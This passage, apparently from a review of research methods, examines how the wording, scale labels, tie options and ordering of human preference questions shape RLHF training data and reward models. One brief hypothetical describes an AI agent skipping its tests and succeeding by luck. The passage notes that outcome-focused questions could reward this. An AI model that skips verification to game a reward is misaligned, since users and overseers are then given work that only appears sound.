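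The usual formula predicts that people will pick the second path 88 per cent of the time if they choose by partial return, and the first path 98 per cent of the time if they choose by regret. People who choose by regret will therefore usually give up two coins, which partial return doesn't explain, so an algorithm that assumes partial return may infer that they dislike coins.

The researchers reworded the question to try to bring people's choices closer to each rule. They also made a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision can turn out badly. This let them test a third rule, change in expected return, which counts the points earned on the path plus any improvement in the vehicle's prospects. The table compares each reworded question with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", which a separate group of the same size answered.

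| Game | Question | Intended rule | People | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tunnels | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 9 | Small but significant shift towards the intended rule |
| No tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 | Slight shift towards the intended rule, not significant |
| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 10 | No significant shift |
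| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | 10 | No significant shift towards the intended rule, but a significant one towards regret |

The researchers had chosen the phrase "to start with" so that people would consider where the vehicle ended up. Instead, it made them judge the vehicle's decisions, and did so more clearly than the question that mentioned decision-making. Even a careful designer may not be able to predict how a new wording will affect people's answers.

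The evidence for any of these shifts is weak. The significance tests compared the groups' answers on each pair of paths, but many of those answers came from the same nine or ten people, so they were not independent. One or two people with an unusual way of playing could have produced a small shift.

The researchers also used the choices to train reward functions and checked how often these led to nearly perfect play. In the game without tunnels, both reworded questions did better than the neutral one. With tunnels, the "start with" question also did better, but the decision-making question helped only when there were many answers to learn from. They judged these differences from graphs, without significance tests.

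Showing people the points or the regret beside each path, or teaching them to calculate these, changed their choices more than rewording the question did. However, choices from people trained to add up points led to worse reward functions than choices from untrained people. An algorithm may therefore fail to learn the right values even when people follow the rule it assumes.

These results have little bearing on questions about single text replies because, as the researchers note, most RLHF for language models treats a reply as one step, which largely removes the differences between the rules. The rules differ again when annotators judge a long task. Suppose one AI agent tests its code carefully but fails because a server goes down, and another skips the tests and succeeds by luck. Asking "Which agent got the better result?" favours the second agent, while asking "Which agent worked better?"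 favours the first. A developer who trains on answers to the first question may teach a model to skip tests.

### Asking which output is worse

Asking "Which is worse?" about two outputs may produce answers that conflict with the answers to "Which is better?" The psychologist Eldar Shafir argued in 1993 that people look for reasons to reject an option when asked the first kind of question and reasons to choose one when asked the second. An option with many strengths and many weaknesses supplies both kinds of reason, so it can be picked as both the better and the worse.

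*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these experiments, in which people considered two holidays. One was exciting, with beautiful scenery but a high price and a long journey. The other was a safe choice with few strong advantages or disadvantages. People tended to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel. The effect may not be reliable, because Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, failed to reproduce it with another of Shafir's problems.

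This effect could change the scores a reward model learns. Suppose a user asks whether to leave their job, and one reply is perceptive and detailed but condescending, while the other is polite and bland. When one group is asked which reply is better, 60 per cent choose the perceptive one, but when another group is asked which is worse, 55 per cent choose it too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the perceptive reply would score 0.41 higher than the bland one based on the first group's answers and 0.20 lower based on the second group's.

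Christian and colleagues suggest that asking people only which reply is better may leave reward models poor at telling bad replies apart. They tested ten publicly available reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word, word fragment and symbol in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are.

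The models' scores varied more among positive words than among negative words. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern, and nine did when the question was about the "best" thing. When the question was about the "worst" thing, the pattern reversed on average, though in only five models. Negative words are good answers to that question, so the models seem to distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones, whatever the topic.

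A comparison with people's judgements supports the same conclusion. Visitors to a website were asked "Which do you rank higher?" and made 1.8 million choices between things such as "sliced bread" and "bike lane". The reward models' rankings correlated weakly with people's for the 100 highest-ranked items (a rank correlation of 0.19) and even more weakly for the 100 lowest (0.08).

This evidence is about reward models, and the claim that annotators' questions caused the pattern is a conjecture, because Christian and colleagues did not compare models trained on answers to "which is better?" with models trained on answers to "which is worse?" The pattern could have other causes, such as training data with few pairs in which both replies are terrible, which would give a model little chance to learn the difference between bad and worse. The website's visitors also answered a positively worded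 question, so their own ranking of the lowest items may be unreliable.

A developer could test the conjecture by showing annotators the same pairs of replies and asking half of them which reply is better and the other half which is worse. If a reward model trained on the "worse" answers ranked harmful replies more accurately, the wording would be the likely reason. Until someone runs this test, a developer who mainly wants to prevent bad replies has some reason to ask which reply is worse, and to make sure annotators see enough bad replies.

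### What "helpful" and "harmless" leave open

Most preference questions name a quality, such as helpfulness, and leave annotators to decide what it means. For an early dataset, Anthropic deliberately let crowd workers rely largely on their own intuitions about "helpfulness" and "harmfulness". It hoped that data reflecting a wide range of views would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

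Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom discretion and compare it to a judge's discretion in applying a general law. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply sends the user to a doctor at once and mentions a possible brain tumour. Another says the user is surely healthy and should sleep more. An annotator who cares most about referring people to experts can sincerely judge the first reply better, and one who cares most about reducing anxiety can sincerely judge the second better.

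To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues took pairs of replies from two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each of 21 principles, GPT-4o judged which reply in a pair followed it better, or that neither did. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies, so annotators had to decide which principles mattered more. In the remaining pairs, either one or more principles favoured the same reply and none favoured the other, or no principle favoured either reply.

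Annotators sometimes went against the principles even when none of them conflicted. They chose the other reply in 28.9 per cent of such cases in Anthropic's data. In the PKU data, where people answered more than one question about each pair, the figure depended on the question:

| Question about the two replies | Choices against the principles |
|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 14.4% |
| Which is more helpful? | 20.0% |
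| Which is safer? | 14.0% |

People's answers therefore departed from the principles more often when the question used the word "helpful" than when it used "safer". This is unsurprising if more of the principles concerned harm, but it shows that the wording of the question affects which values end up in the training data.

Buyl and colleagues describe choices that contradict the principles as arbitrary, which seems too strong. The researchers applied the 21 principles after the annotators had chosen, so the annotators were not trying to follow them. The principles can also count as agreeing when just one of them favoured a reply and the other 20 were neutral. An annotator might then have had a good reason for choosing the other reply that was not on the list.

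The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. When GPT-4o chose the better reply, its choices went against the principles less than 1 per cent of the time, but they were being compared with its own judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices went against the principles in 9.3 per cent of cases in Anthropic's data and DeepSeek-V3's in 15.6 per cent. These models could decline to choose, which kept some close cases out of their figures.

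*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets the same choices as people misreading or ignoring the principles, and concludes that the principles a developer writes down can differ greatly from those annotators enforce. The annotators were not working from this list, so the figures do not show misreading, but the warning is sensible. For example, a developer who asks for the more "harmless" reply has not decided whether frightening an ill person counts as harm.

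One remedy is to find out afterwards what the word meant to people. Buyl and colleagues count how often annotators side with each principle in pairs where two principles conflict. If annotators followed "refer to experts" over "reduce anxiety" in 75 per cent of such conflicts, the formula used for outputs would score the first principle ln 3 higher than the second. The developer can then check whether they wanted that priority.

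The other remedy is to ask a narrower question. People need less discretion to judge which reply gives more help with an illegal act than to judge which is more harmless. But a narrow question can miss what matters, since a reply might give no help with a crime and still be cruel. People may also be stricter when they apply a narrow criterion than when they judge the whole reply, as they were with the office clothes and school meals in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment.

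### Whose judgement the question asks for

Even when a question clearly defines the quality to be rated, annotators may not know whose opinion to give. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they judge as the designers would if the designers had time. In the evidence role, they help the designers find out something, such as whether a claim is true or what the public finds offensive. In the authority role, they help decide what the model should do, like members of a small legislature.

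Suppose an assistant tells a joke with a mild swear word. An annotator finds it harmless, expects most people to be offended, and knows that the company permits mild swearing. The table adapts some of Coyne's sample questions to this case.

| Role | Question | This annotator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this reply fit company policy? | Yes |
| Evidence | Do you think most people would find this reply offensive? | Yes |
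| Authority | Do you think the system should not be able to produce this reply? | No |

The annotator would keep the joke according to the first and third answers, but a developer who treats the second as a vote would remove it. If the question is only "Is this reply offensive?", different annotators may take on different roles, and the developer will not know which role each one took. Coyne finds this problem in the instructions for InstructGPT contractors, who had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but were not told by whose standard. This ambiguity may be one reason for the low agreement between annotators in many projects, though Coyne does not test it. A developer could test it by giving random groups the three questions and comparing agreement within each group with agreement on the vague question.

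The role also determines how a developer should check the answers. Under extension, a developer can reasonably compare annotators' answers with the designers' own and drop annotators who often differ, as OpenAI did when choosing contractors for InstructGPT. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, dropping those people removes information the query was meant to collect. High agreement is a good sign when annotators are checking facts, but not when they are supposed to represent a divided public.

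According to Coyne, some combinations of roles contradict each other. An annotator can't independently decide what the model should do if the designers overrule every answer they dislike. A developer who overrules annotators this way and then tells the public that ordinary people chose the model's behaviour is shifting responsibility to people who had little power. Coyne recommends choosing a role separately for each dimension. For example, a developer might ask experts whether medical advice is correct and ask a representative group how blunt an assistant should be.

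### Telling people that they are training an AI

Many queries also tell people what their answers are for, and this can change how they respond. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject those they consider unfair.

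In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The researchers told about half of them that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the others did, but about as many fair ones.

The hope of getting better offers for themselves later is unlikely to fully explain why people who were told about the training rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than people who had heard nothing about training, and about as many as people who expected to face the AI themselves.

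*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Treiman and colleagues invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before continued to behave differently. In three further experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), people could earn more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers while training the AI. They still rejected the offers, which the researchers interpret as a sign of intuition rather than calculation.

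The 2023 experiments leave some doubt about the cause. Unlike the control group, people in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam on every round. Some may have felt watched, which could have made them stricter about fairness. People also had little money at stake. They received 5 per cent of the amount from one randomly selected round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

If the effect carries over to preference queries, annotators may choose the reply they think an AI should give everyone, even if they would rather receive the other one. Someone who enjoys flattery might choose the more critical reply because they don't want AI models to flatter people. The answer would be a sincere opinion about how the model should behave, but a poor guide to what that person would enjoy. Developers need to know what a person would enjoy if they want to personalise an assistant, but may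 prefer opinions about how the model should behave if they are setting a default for everyone.

Because the effect persists, a developer who surveys experienced annotators about their own tastes can't assume that telling them "this will not train a model" will return them to their ordinary answers. Nobody has yet shown how large the effect is for text replies, where annotators give up nothing by choosing one over another.

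People's beliefs about the AI's abilities can also affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), 259 people each compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Introductions that changed people's beliefs about what the car could do significantly changed their preferences. The researchers averaged each person's answers before testing the difference, which avoids treating one person's answers as independent evidence. Beliefs about a model's abilities probably affect preferences about text too. An annotator may prefer a reply with a calculation if they trust the model's arithmetic, but a reply that tells the user to consult an accountant if they don't.

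### Whether to steer answers on purpose

Since every wording has some influence, a developer could choose one that produces the most useful answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue. If people don't follow the rule that an algorithm assumes, the algorithm will learn the wrong values, as in the example of the coins. The developer can look for a rule that describes people's answers more accurately, or word the question so that people follow the assumed rule more closely. The researchers say that rewording the question changes how people express their values without changing the values themselves.

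They also point out that answers to "Which path do you prefer?" do not fit the usual assumption that people judge by partial return. In one of their experiments, some people were trained to use partial return and others received no steering. The second group followed regret more closely than the first followed partial return. A developer who asks the neutral question and assumes partial return will therefore also make errors, even without trying to influence anyone.

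The main objection is that the claim about values is hard to check outside the game. The researchers first taught every participant the scoring, so they could compare the learned rewards with what people were supposed to value. There is no such scoring when an annotator compares two replies to a panicking user. If a new wording makes more people choose the blunt reply, the developer cannot tell whether those people are expressing the same values more clearly or judging by different ones.

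A question like "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" may also leave preferences unchanged, because anyone who knows the scoring can work out the correct answer. People who shifted towards partial return may have answered the new question correctly while still preferring the other path. Their answers would not be distorted, as long as the developer treats them as judgements about immediate outcomes and does not report them as what people wanted.

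Coyne's roles help settle part of the dispute. Wording that makes the designers' standard clearer improves the measurement if annotators are there to apply that standard. But if they are there to say what they want, wording that pushes them towards the designers' preferred answer defeats the purpose. "Choose the reply that shows better judgement, even if it is less pleasant to read" could be a good instruction in the first case and a leading question in the second.

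A developer can test how wording affects the answers by giving each of two wordings to a random half of the annotators, as survey researchers do, and comparing how the two halves order the replies. If one wording makes every reply look somewhat less acceptable but the order stays the same, the developer can still train on the order. If the order changes, the two questions are measuring different things, and the developer has to decide which one the model should learn.

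It may be worth learning how people judge both outcomes and decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different rules, and give the example of a lottery. Winning is a better outcome than losing, even if buying a ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could use both judgments if it had a record of which question produced each answer, but without that record the mixed answers would appear contradictory.

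## How labels, answer options and order change the answers

After wording a question, a developer still has to decide how to label the scale, which answers to offer and what to show annotators first. People use the labels, options and order as clues to what the question means.

### The numbers on a scale

In 1988, a German polling institute asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life, using an eleven-rung ladder that ran from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. Some people saw the rungs numbered from 0 to 10, and others saw them numbered from −5 to +5. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34 per cent of the first group chose the middle rung or lower, compared with 13 per cent of the second. With both scales converted to 0 to 10, the groups averaged 6.4 and 7.3.

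The researchers think the numbers changed what the words meant. "Not at all successful" seems to describe someone who has had no particular success when it appears beside a 0, but someone who has failed when it appears beside a −5. A person with an ordinary career might therefore choose a rating near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0 but well above the bottom of the one that starts at −5.

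When students answered a similar questionnaire anonymously, the numbering had much the same effect on their ratings of their parents as on their ratings of themselves. This suggests that the effect is not just due to people disliking giving themselves a negative number. In another experiment, 22 students saw a stranger's rating of satisfaction with his or her own health and guessed how often the stranger had seen a doctor in the past month. The rating was the second-lowest option on either scale, but students guessed an average of 1.0 visits when it was 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, and 2.2 when it was −4 on the scale starting at −5.

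Negative numbers can also push answers down. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) compared the same two numberings, −5 to +5 and 0 to 10, with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain. People rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", and the scale from −5 to +5 produced lower averages. For the effect on people around the world, 82 per cent chose a point below the middle on that scale, compared with 71 per cent on the scale from 0 to 10. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used the negative numbers to show how serious they thought the problem was.

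Another explanation fits both studies: a 0 in the middle of the scale clearly separates the two sides, so people may move further towards the side they already favour. Fewer people chose the middle point on the scale from −5 to +5 (9 per cent in the German survey, compared with 20 per cent on the other scale). Most people thought well of their own lives and badly of climate change, which would explain why the answers moved in opposite directions. Neither study tested this explanation.

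Schwarz and colleagues recommend choosing numbers that match what the scale measures, either the amount of one quality or a position between two opposites. Numbers from 0 upwards suit a question about how much jargon an output contains, because an output can have none. Gentleness and bluntness are more like opposites, so −5 to +5 might be clearer. The developer should use the same numbers when comparing two versions of a model. Changing them could raise ratings by 0.9 points, as in the German survey, and that rise could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

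Renumbering a scale can change people's answers even when neither version uses negative numbers. Bottoni and Aizpurua cite a Pew Research Center experiment that renumbered a left–right political scale from 0–6 to 1–7. Fewer people then chose the middle, and more chose the lower end.

### Words for every point

Bottoni and Aizpurua also describe a proposal that, of these clues, people pay most attention to words, then to numbers, and then to purely visual features. Labeling each point is therefore a direct way to control what the points mean. Schwarz and colleagues cite evidence that people answer more reliably when every point has a label than when only the ends do. A label such as "correct, with one minor omission" shows every annotator what a 4 means, and an example output at that position can do the same.

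Labelling every point has its own risks. On a scale of "terrible", "poor", "good", "very good" and "excellent", three of the five labels are favourable and none means "average", so an annotator who finds an output average has to call it either poor or good. Words can also make the steps uneven, whereas numbers alone suggest equal steps. People may avoid the ends of a scale if the labels there are very strong. For example, the slider in the PRISM study ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and a careful annotator might never call an output perfect.

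The usual advice is to give a rating scale seven points, plus or minus two. According to Schwarz and colleagues, seven-point scales seem to do best on reliability, on the share of people who can't decide, and on how well people can tell the points apart. This advice comes from surveys, not ratings of AI outputs, but it suggests that a scale from one to ten is a little too fine. It would probably also be hard to write ten distinct labels for a quality like bluntness.

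A scale from one to ten also has a midpoint of 5.5, so someone who wants an assistant to be neither gentle nor blunt has to answer 5 or 6. Many people probably think of 5 as the middle. If 40 of 100 annotators want the middle and all 40 write 5, the average for all 100 will be 0.2 points too low. If 20 of them write 5 and 20 write 6, the average will be right, but the developer may mistake them for two groups with different tastes.

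Scales from 1 to 9 or from 0 to 10 avoid this problem. A developer may also leave out the middle on purpose to make people take a side. Labeling 5 "slightly gentle" and 6 "slightly blunt" would then show annotators that they are taking a side.

### Forcing a choice or allowing a tie

Many pairs of outputs seem equally good or equally bad to the person comparing them. *TODO* (2024) reports that 29.4 per cent of votes were ties in an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models. Without a tie option, these voters would have had to pick a winner.

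Wang and colleagues left out the no-preference option to make annotators look more closely. This can work if people who feel unsure still pick the better output more than half the time. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes 10,000 simulated experiments that offered the option. Observers chose it whenever the difference seemed smaller than a certain threshold, and the analysis counted it as half a vote for each side. The estimates became more precise but understated the real differences, because observers had reported no difference where there was one.

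The case for allowing ties starts from the opposite assumption. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people who see no difference pick at random when they have to choose. Their answers then look like real preferences, and a reward model trained on them misjudges how strong people's preferences are. The remedy is to record the ties and use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for them. In one such version, the chance that a person chooses A is:

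P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + θe^b)

The number θ is at least 1, and it is higher when people are more willing to call a tie. If θ is 1, nobody calls a tie, and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

If 50 of 100 people choose A, 10 choose B and 40 call a tie, the gap between A's and B's scores depends on what the developer does with the ties.

| Treatment of the 40 ties | Result used | Gap between A and B |
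|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50 to 10 | 1.61 |
| Make these people choose, and they choose at random | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |
| Use the formula, which gives θ = 3 | 50, 10 and 40 ties | 1.10 |

Dropping the ties makes A's lead look almost twice as large as forcing a random choice does. How ties are counted matters most when a developer compares a model with a slightly improved version. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties are concentrated among closely matched models. Lee drops them and describes the result as a best case, because other ways of counting them make the models look even closer. If people who express a preference choose one model 56 per cent of the time, a developer using Lee's formula would need about 730 judgments, not counting ties, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

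The dispute therefore depends on how people choose when they would rather call a tie. Wang and colleagues' data suggest that people don't always guess, since annotators often agreed on which of two outputs was better even when both had the same helpfulness rating. But forced choices still produced ties in 22 per cent of tasks, where annotators disagreed and their choices averaged out to no preference, and the researchers left those tasks out of the training data.

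A developer can find out whether ties hide real preferences by letting people call a tie and then asking which output they would pick if they had to. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* describes this procedure as a way to build matching datasets with and without ties. If the second answers split evenly on pairs where one output is known to be slightly better, people are guessing, and the developer should keep the ties. If most people pick the better output, forcing a choice recovers a real preference. The extra question adds time only on pairs that people call ties.

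### "Both bad" and "don't know"

A tie can mean that both outputs are excellent or that both are useless. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, separated the two by letting listeners answer "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The last two options give a developer some of the information about acceptability that a pairwise choice normally leaves out, without a separate rating.

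To let annotators reject both outputs and still compare them, a developer could ask which output is better and then whether the better one is acceptable. An annotator who can only answer "both bad" about two dangerous replies can't say which is less dangerous. Wang and colleagues told annotators to use "Neither response is valid" only when both outputs were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, and they excluded those answers. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns nothing from the excluded ones.

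Answering "don't know" is different from saying that two outputs are equally good. Someone without medical training may not know which of two pieces of advice on drug doses is correct, even if one is better. Eckman and colleagues describe a long debate among survey researchers over this option. Some think it lets people avoid the effort of forming an opinion. Others think that having no opinion is a legitimate answer, and that forcing people to give an opinion makes the data worse.

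There is little evidence so far that people will overuse a "don't know" option. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the annotators could choose it. Fewer than 3 per cent did, and the overall distribution of answers did not change. In another study, annotators who could mark their answers as uncertain did so more often for some kinds of text, and a model trained on the task also did worse on those. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, still considers the value of the option unclear. An option that so few people choose will do little harm, but it will also prevent few guesses. It may be more useful for preference questions that require specialist knowledge, where more annotators would have good reason to choose it.

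### Which output comes first

Annotators may favour an output because of its position on the screen. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people preferred the second output in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. With roughly 9,000 tasks, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. The output people read last may have impressed them more, or stronger models may have produced more of the second outputs. The ratings have a similar pattern, with the second output rated more helpful in 39.3 per cent of tasks and the first in 33.9 per cent. Better second outputs could explain this, but so could position, because the same people gave the ratings while looking at the same pairs. Most of the gap came from slight preferences (18.5 per cent for the second output and 14.8 per cent for the first), which either explanation could produce.

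Showing each pair in one order to half the annotators and in the reverse order to the other half would have revealed whether position caused the gap, and would have removed most of any resulting bias. If position explains the whole gap, its effect in the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding 0.13 to the score of whichever output comes second. An output that people would otherwise choose 75 per cent of the time would then win about 77 per cent of the time in the second position and 72 per cent in the first, which still averages almost exactly 75 per cent.

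The danger is greater if one model's outputs always come second. Even if the two models were equally good, people would choose that model's outputs 53 per cent of the time, and by Lee's formula about 2,500 choices would be enough to conclude, with apparent confidence, that it was better.

Developers should also record the position in which each output originally appeared. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined three sets of human preferences and randomly assigned the outputs in each pair to positions A and B. This is sensible for testing AI judges, but it makes people's choices split about evenly between A and B, however they split on the original screens. The shuffled data therefore can't be used to tell whether position influenced people's choices.

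AI judges can be far more sensitive to position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), twelve AI judges kept their verdict in only 64.8 per cent of comparisons when the two outputs changed places. They chose the first position in both orders 15.0 per cent of the time and the second position in both orders 4.2 per cent. The preference for the first position was strongest when they judged relevance and weakest when they judged naturalness. Running an AI judge twice, once in each order, is cheap. Asking people twice doubles the cost, and they may remember their first answer, so it is better to vary the order between annotators.

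### Order across a session

Answers also depend on when in a session an item appears. In an experiment Beck describes, people judged tweets to be less hateful after seeing a more hateful one. Mathur and colleagues found some similar contrast effects. In a later experiment, people became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the session went on. They may have become tired, bored or used to the language, but Eckman and colleagues note that the experiment could not separate these causes.

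The usual remedy is again a separate random order for each annotator. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) still recommends this, along with recording how long people spend on each item. Random order keeps comparisons between outputs fair, but it doesn't restore the standard people applied at the start. If annotators reject 30 per cent of outputs early on and 26 per cent by the end, the overall rejection rate will still be about 28 per cent. A developer who needs to know the share of unacceptable outputs may need shorter sessions.

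Random order also conflicts with methods that use earlier answers to choose the next pair. These methods tend to move towards pairs that are hard to decide, so annotators would face the hardest pairs when they are most tired. Eckman and colleagues knew of no research that had weighed the model's training needs against the effect of order on annotators.

### Asking for the overall choice first

A developer who wants both an overall choice and judgements of particular qualities must decide which to ask for first. Wang and colleagues asked for the detailed ratings first. Anand and colleagues started with the overall choice in a study where more than 1,900 listeners made over 120,000 comparisons between seven speech systems. Listeners had to submit that choice before seeing any other question. The software then locked it and asked them to compare the same two recordings on six qualities, including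 clear pronunciation, expressiveness and background noise.

The researchers wanted the overall choice to record an immediate impression. They also worried about asking for too much at once, and about people making up reasons for a choice afterwards. A listener who has just answered six detailed questions may add up the answers instead of reporting which recording they liked, or may give weight to a quality, such as background noise, that they would not have noticed without the question.

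Asking for the overall choice first keeps the detailed questions from influencing it, but the choice may then affect the detailed answers. Someone who has just picked recording A may judge it more expressive in order to be consistent. In the study, a model trained on the detailed answers correctly predicted the overall choice 86.1 per cent of the time in languages left out of its training, and expressiveness and pronunciation were the best predictors. Listeners may have based their choice on those qualities, or the choice may have influenced how they judged them. Every listener answered in the same order, so the study can't show how much the order affected the answers.

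For AI outputs, whether to ask for the overall choice or the detailed questions first probably depends on what the developer wants to know. If the aim is to learn which reply a user would like, the overall choice should come first. If one reply contains a factual error that takes some effort to find, asking the detailed questions first may help annotators notice it before they choose. Under the locked design, an annotator who discovered the error during the second step could not change their answer.

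Beck and colleagues measured an effect of question order in a 2022 experiment on tweets. People called 46.6 per cent of the tweets hateful when the question about hate speech came before one about offensive language, and 39.3 per cent when it came after.

### Five versions of the same task

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether such differences carry over to models trained on the answers. They recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly gave each of them one of five versions of a task. Everyone read the same definitions and labelled up to 50 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

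The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on the answers from each version and tested it on answers from all five. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Version | Called offensive | Called hateful | Model's accuracy, offensive | Model's accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
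| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hateful, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| E: all tweets for offensive, then all again for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

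People used both labels least when the labels appeared on the same screen. They may have ticked one box and moved on, even though they could tick both. Seeing the labels together may also have made people exaggerate the difference between them, so that a hateful tweet no longer seemed "offensive" as well. The hateful label came first on that screen, and the researchers regret not testing the reverse order.

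Fatigue may explain some of the other differences. In versions D and E, people went through all their tweets twice, and they used each label less in the version where it came second. The drop was 4.6 points for offensive tweets and 1.7 for hateful ones.

The effects on the trained models were smaller, at most 3.0 points for offensive tweets and 2.3 for hateful ones. Models did no better on answers from the version they had learned from than on answers from other versions, so the versions may have changed how readily people applied a label more than what they considered offensive.

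Eckman and colleagues cite the comparison of A with B as clear evidence that separate questions produce better training data. Kern and colleagues more cautiously conclude that no version was clearly the best. B's model did better than A's on both labels in the table, but A's did marginally better for hateful tweets on another common measure. The test answers also came from the five versions, so there was no independent standard for which tweets were hateful. Kern and colleagues suggest using several versions in one project so that the data do not depend on the quirks of a single design.

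None of these experiments asked people for a preference between AI outputs. A person judging whether a tweet is offensive needs a cut-off, and a change of layout can move it. Someone choosing between two outputs only has to compare them, so pairwise choices may be less affected by this kind of shift. Questions about whether a single output is acceptable, and screens that collect several ratings at once, are more like the tweet task.

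### Whether people and AI models react alike

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, label the same 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the models judged the two labels together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state their confidence.

The models answered consistently when the same version of a query was repeated (median kappa 0.91), but less consistently across versions (0.76). Asking a model how confident it was raised the share of tweets it called offensive by an average of 2.3 percentage points, while showing six tweets at a time lowered that share by 5.9 points. Consistent answers to a repeated query are therefore weak evidence that a different layout would produce the same answers.

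Judging both labels together instead of separately appeared to affect people and models in opposite ways. The share of tweets called offensive fell by 6.0 percentage points for people but rose by 2.7 points for models.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the two changes were not the same. People ticked whichever labels applied and could stop after one, while the models had to write yes or no for each label. The 2.7-point rise also comes from prompts that listed offensive language first, whereas the human screen listed hate speech first. With hate speech first in the prompts, the rise was only 1.1 points. The seven models also differed so much that the average rise was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for those differences.

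Even so, the results give no reason to expect language models and people to react alike. Testing a new layout on a language model before paying annotators may catch unclear instructions, but only a test with people will show how the layout changes their answers.

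## Whether the answers record a preference

An annotator who rates the same reply 80 on Monday and 40 on Friday may have noticed different things about it each day, had no opinion on either day, or misread the scale once. A developer who trains on both ratings treats them as preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out what the answers reflect before refining how they combine them.

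### Four things an answer may be

A stable preference exists before the question, and the person would express it again on another day or under different wording. A constructed preference forms while the person is answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other answers are products of the instrument, either of the query itself or of the way people handle it. The table shows how each could arise when annotators compare the blunt and warm replies to the panicking user, and what Ghafouri and colleagues would do about it.

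| Answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | The annotator has long disliked being comforted by software and always picks the blunt reply. | Train on it |
| Constructed preference | The annotator notices the word "panicking" and picks the warm reply, but would have picked the blunt one after noticing "tomorrow". | Improve the query and interpret the answer with caution |
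| Non-attitude | The annotator doesn't care which reply is better and clicks one because the screen requires it. | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Product of the instrument | The annotator thinks that 1 is the best score. | Fix the query or screen annotators |

### People who answer without an opinion

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

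People's answers matched about equally well whether they were given two or four years apart. If people had gradually changed their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that most people either had a fixed opinion or answered at random. This explanation fitted the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity.

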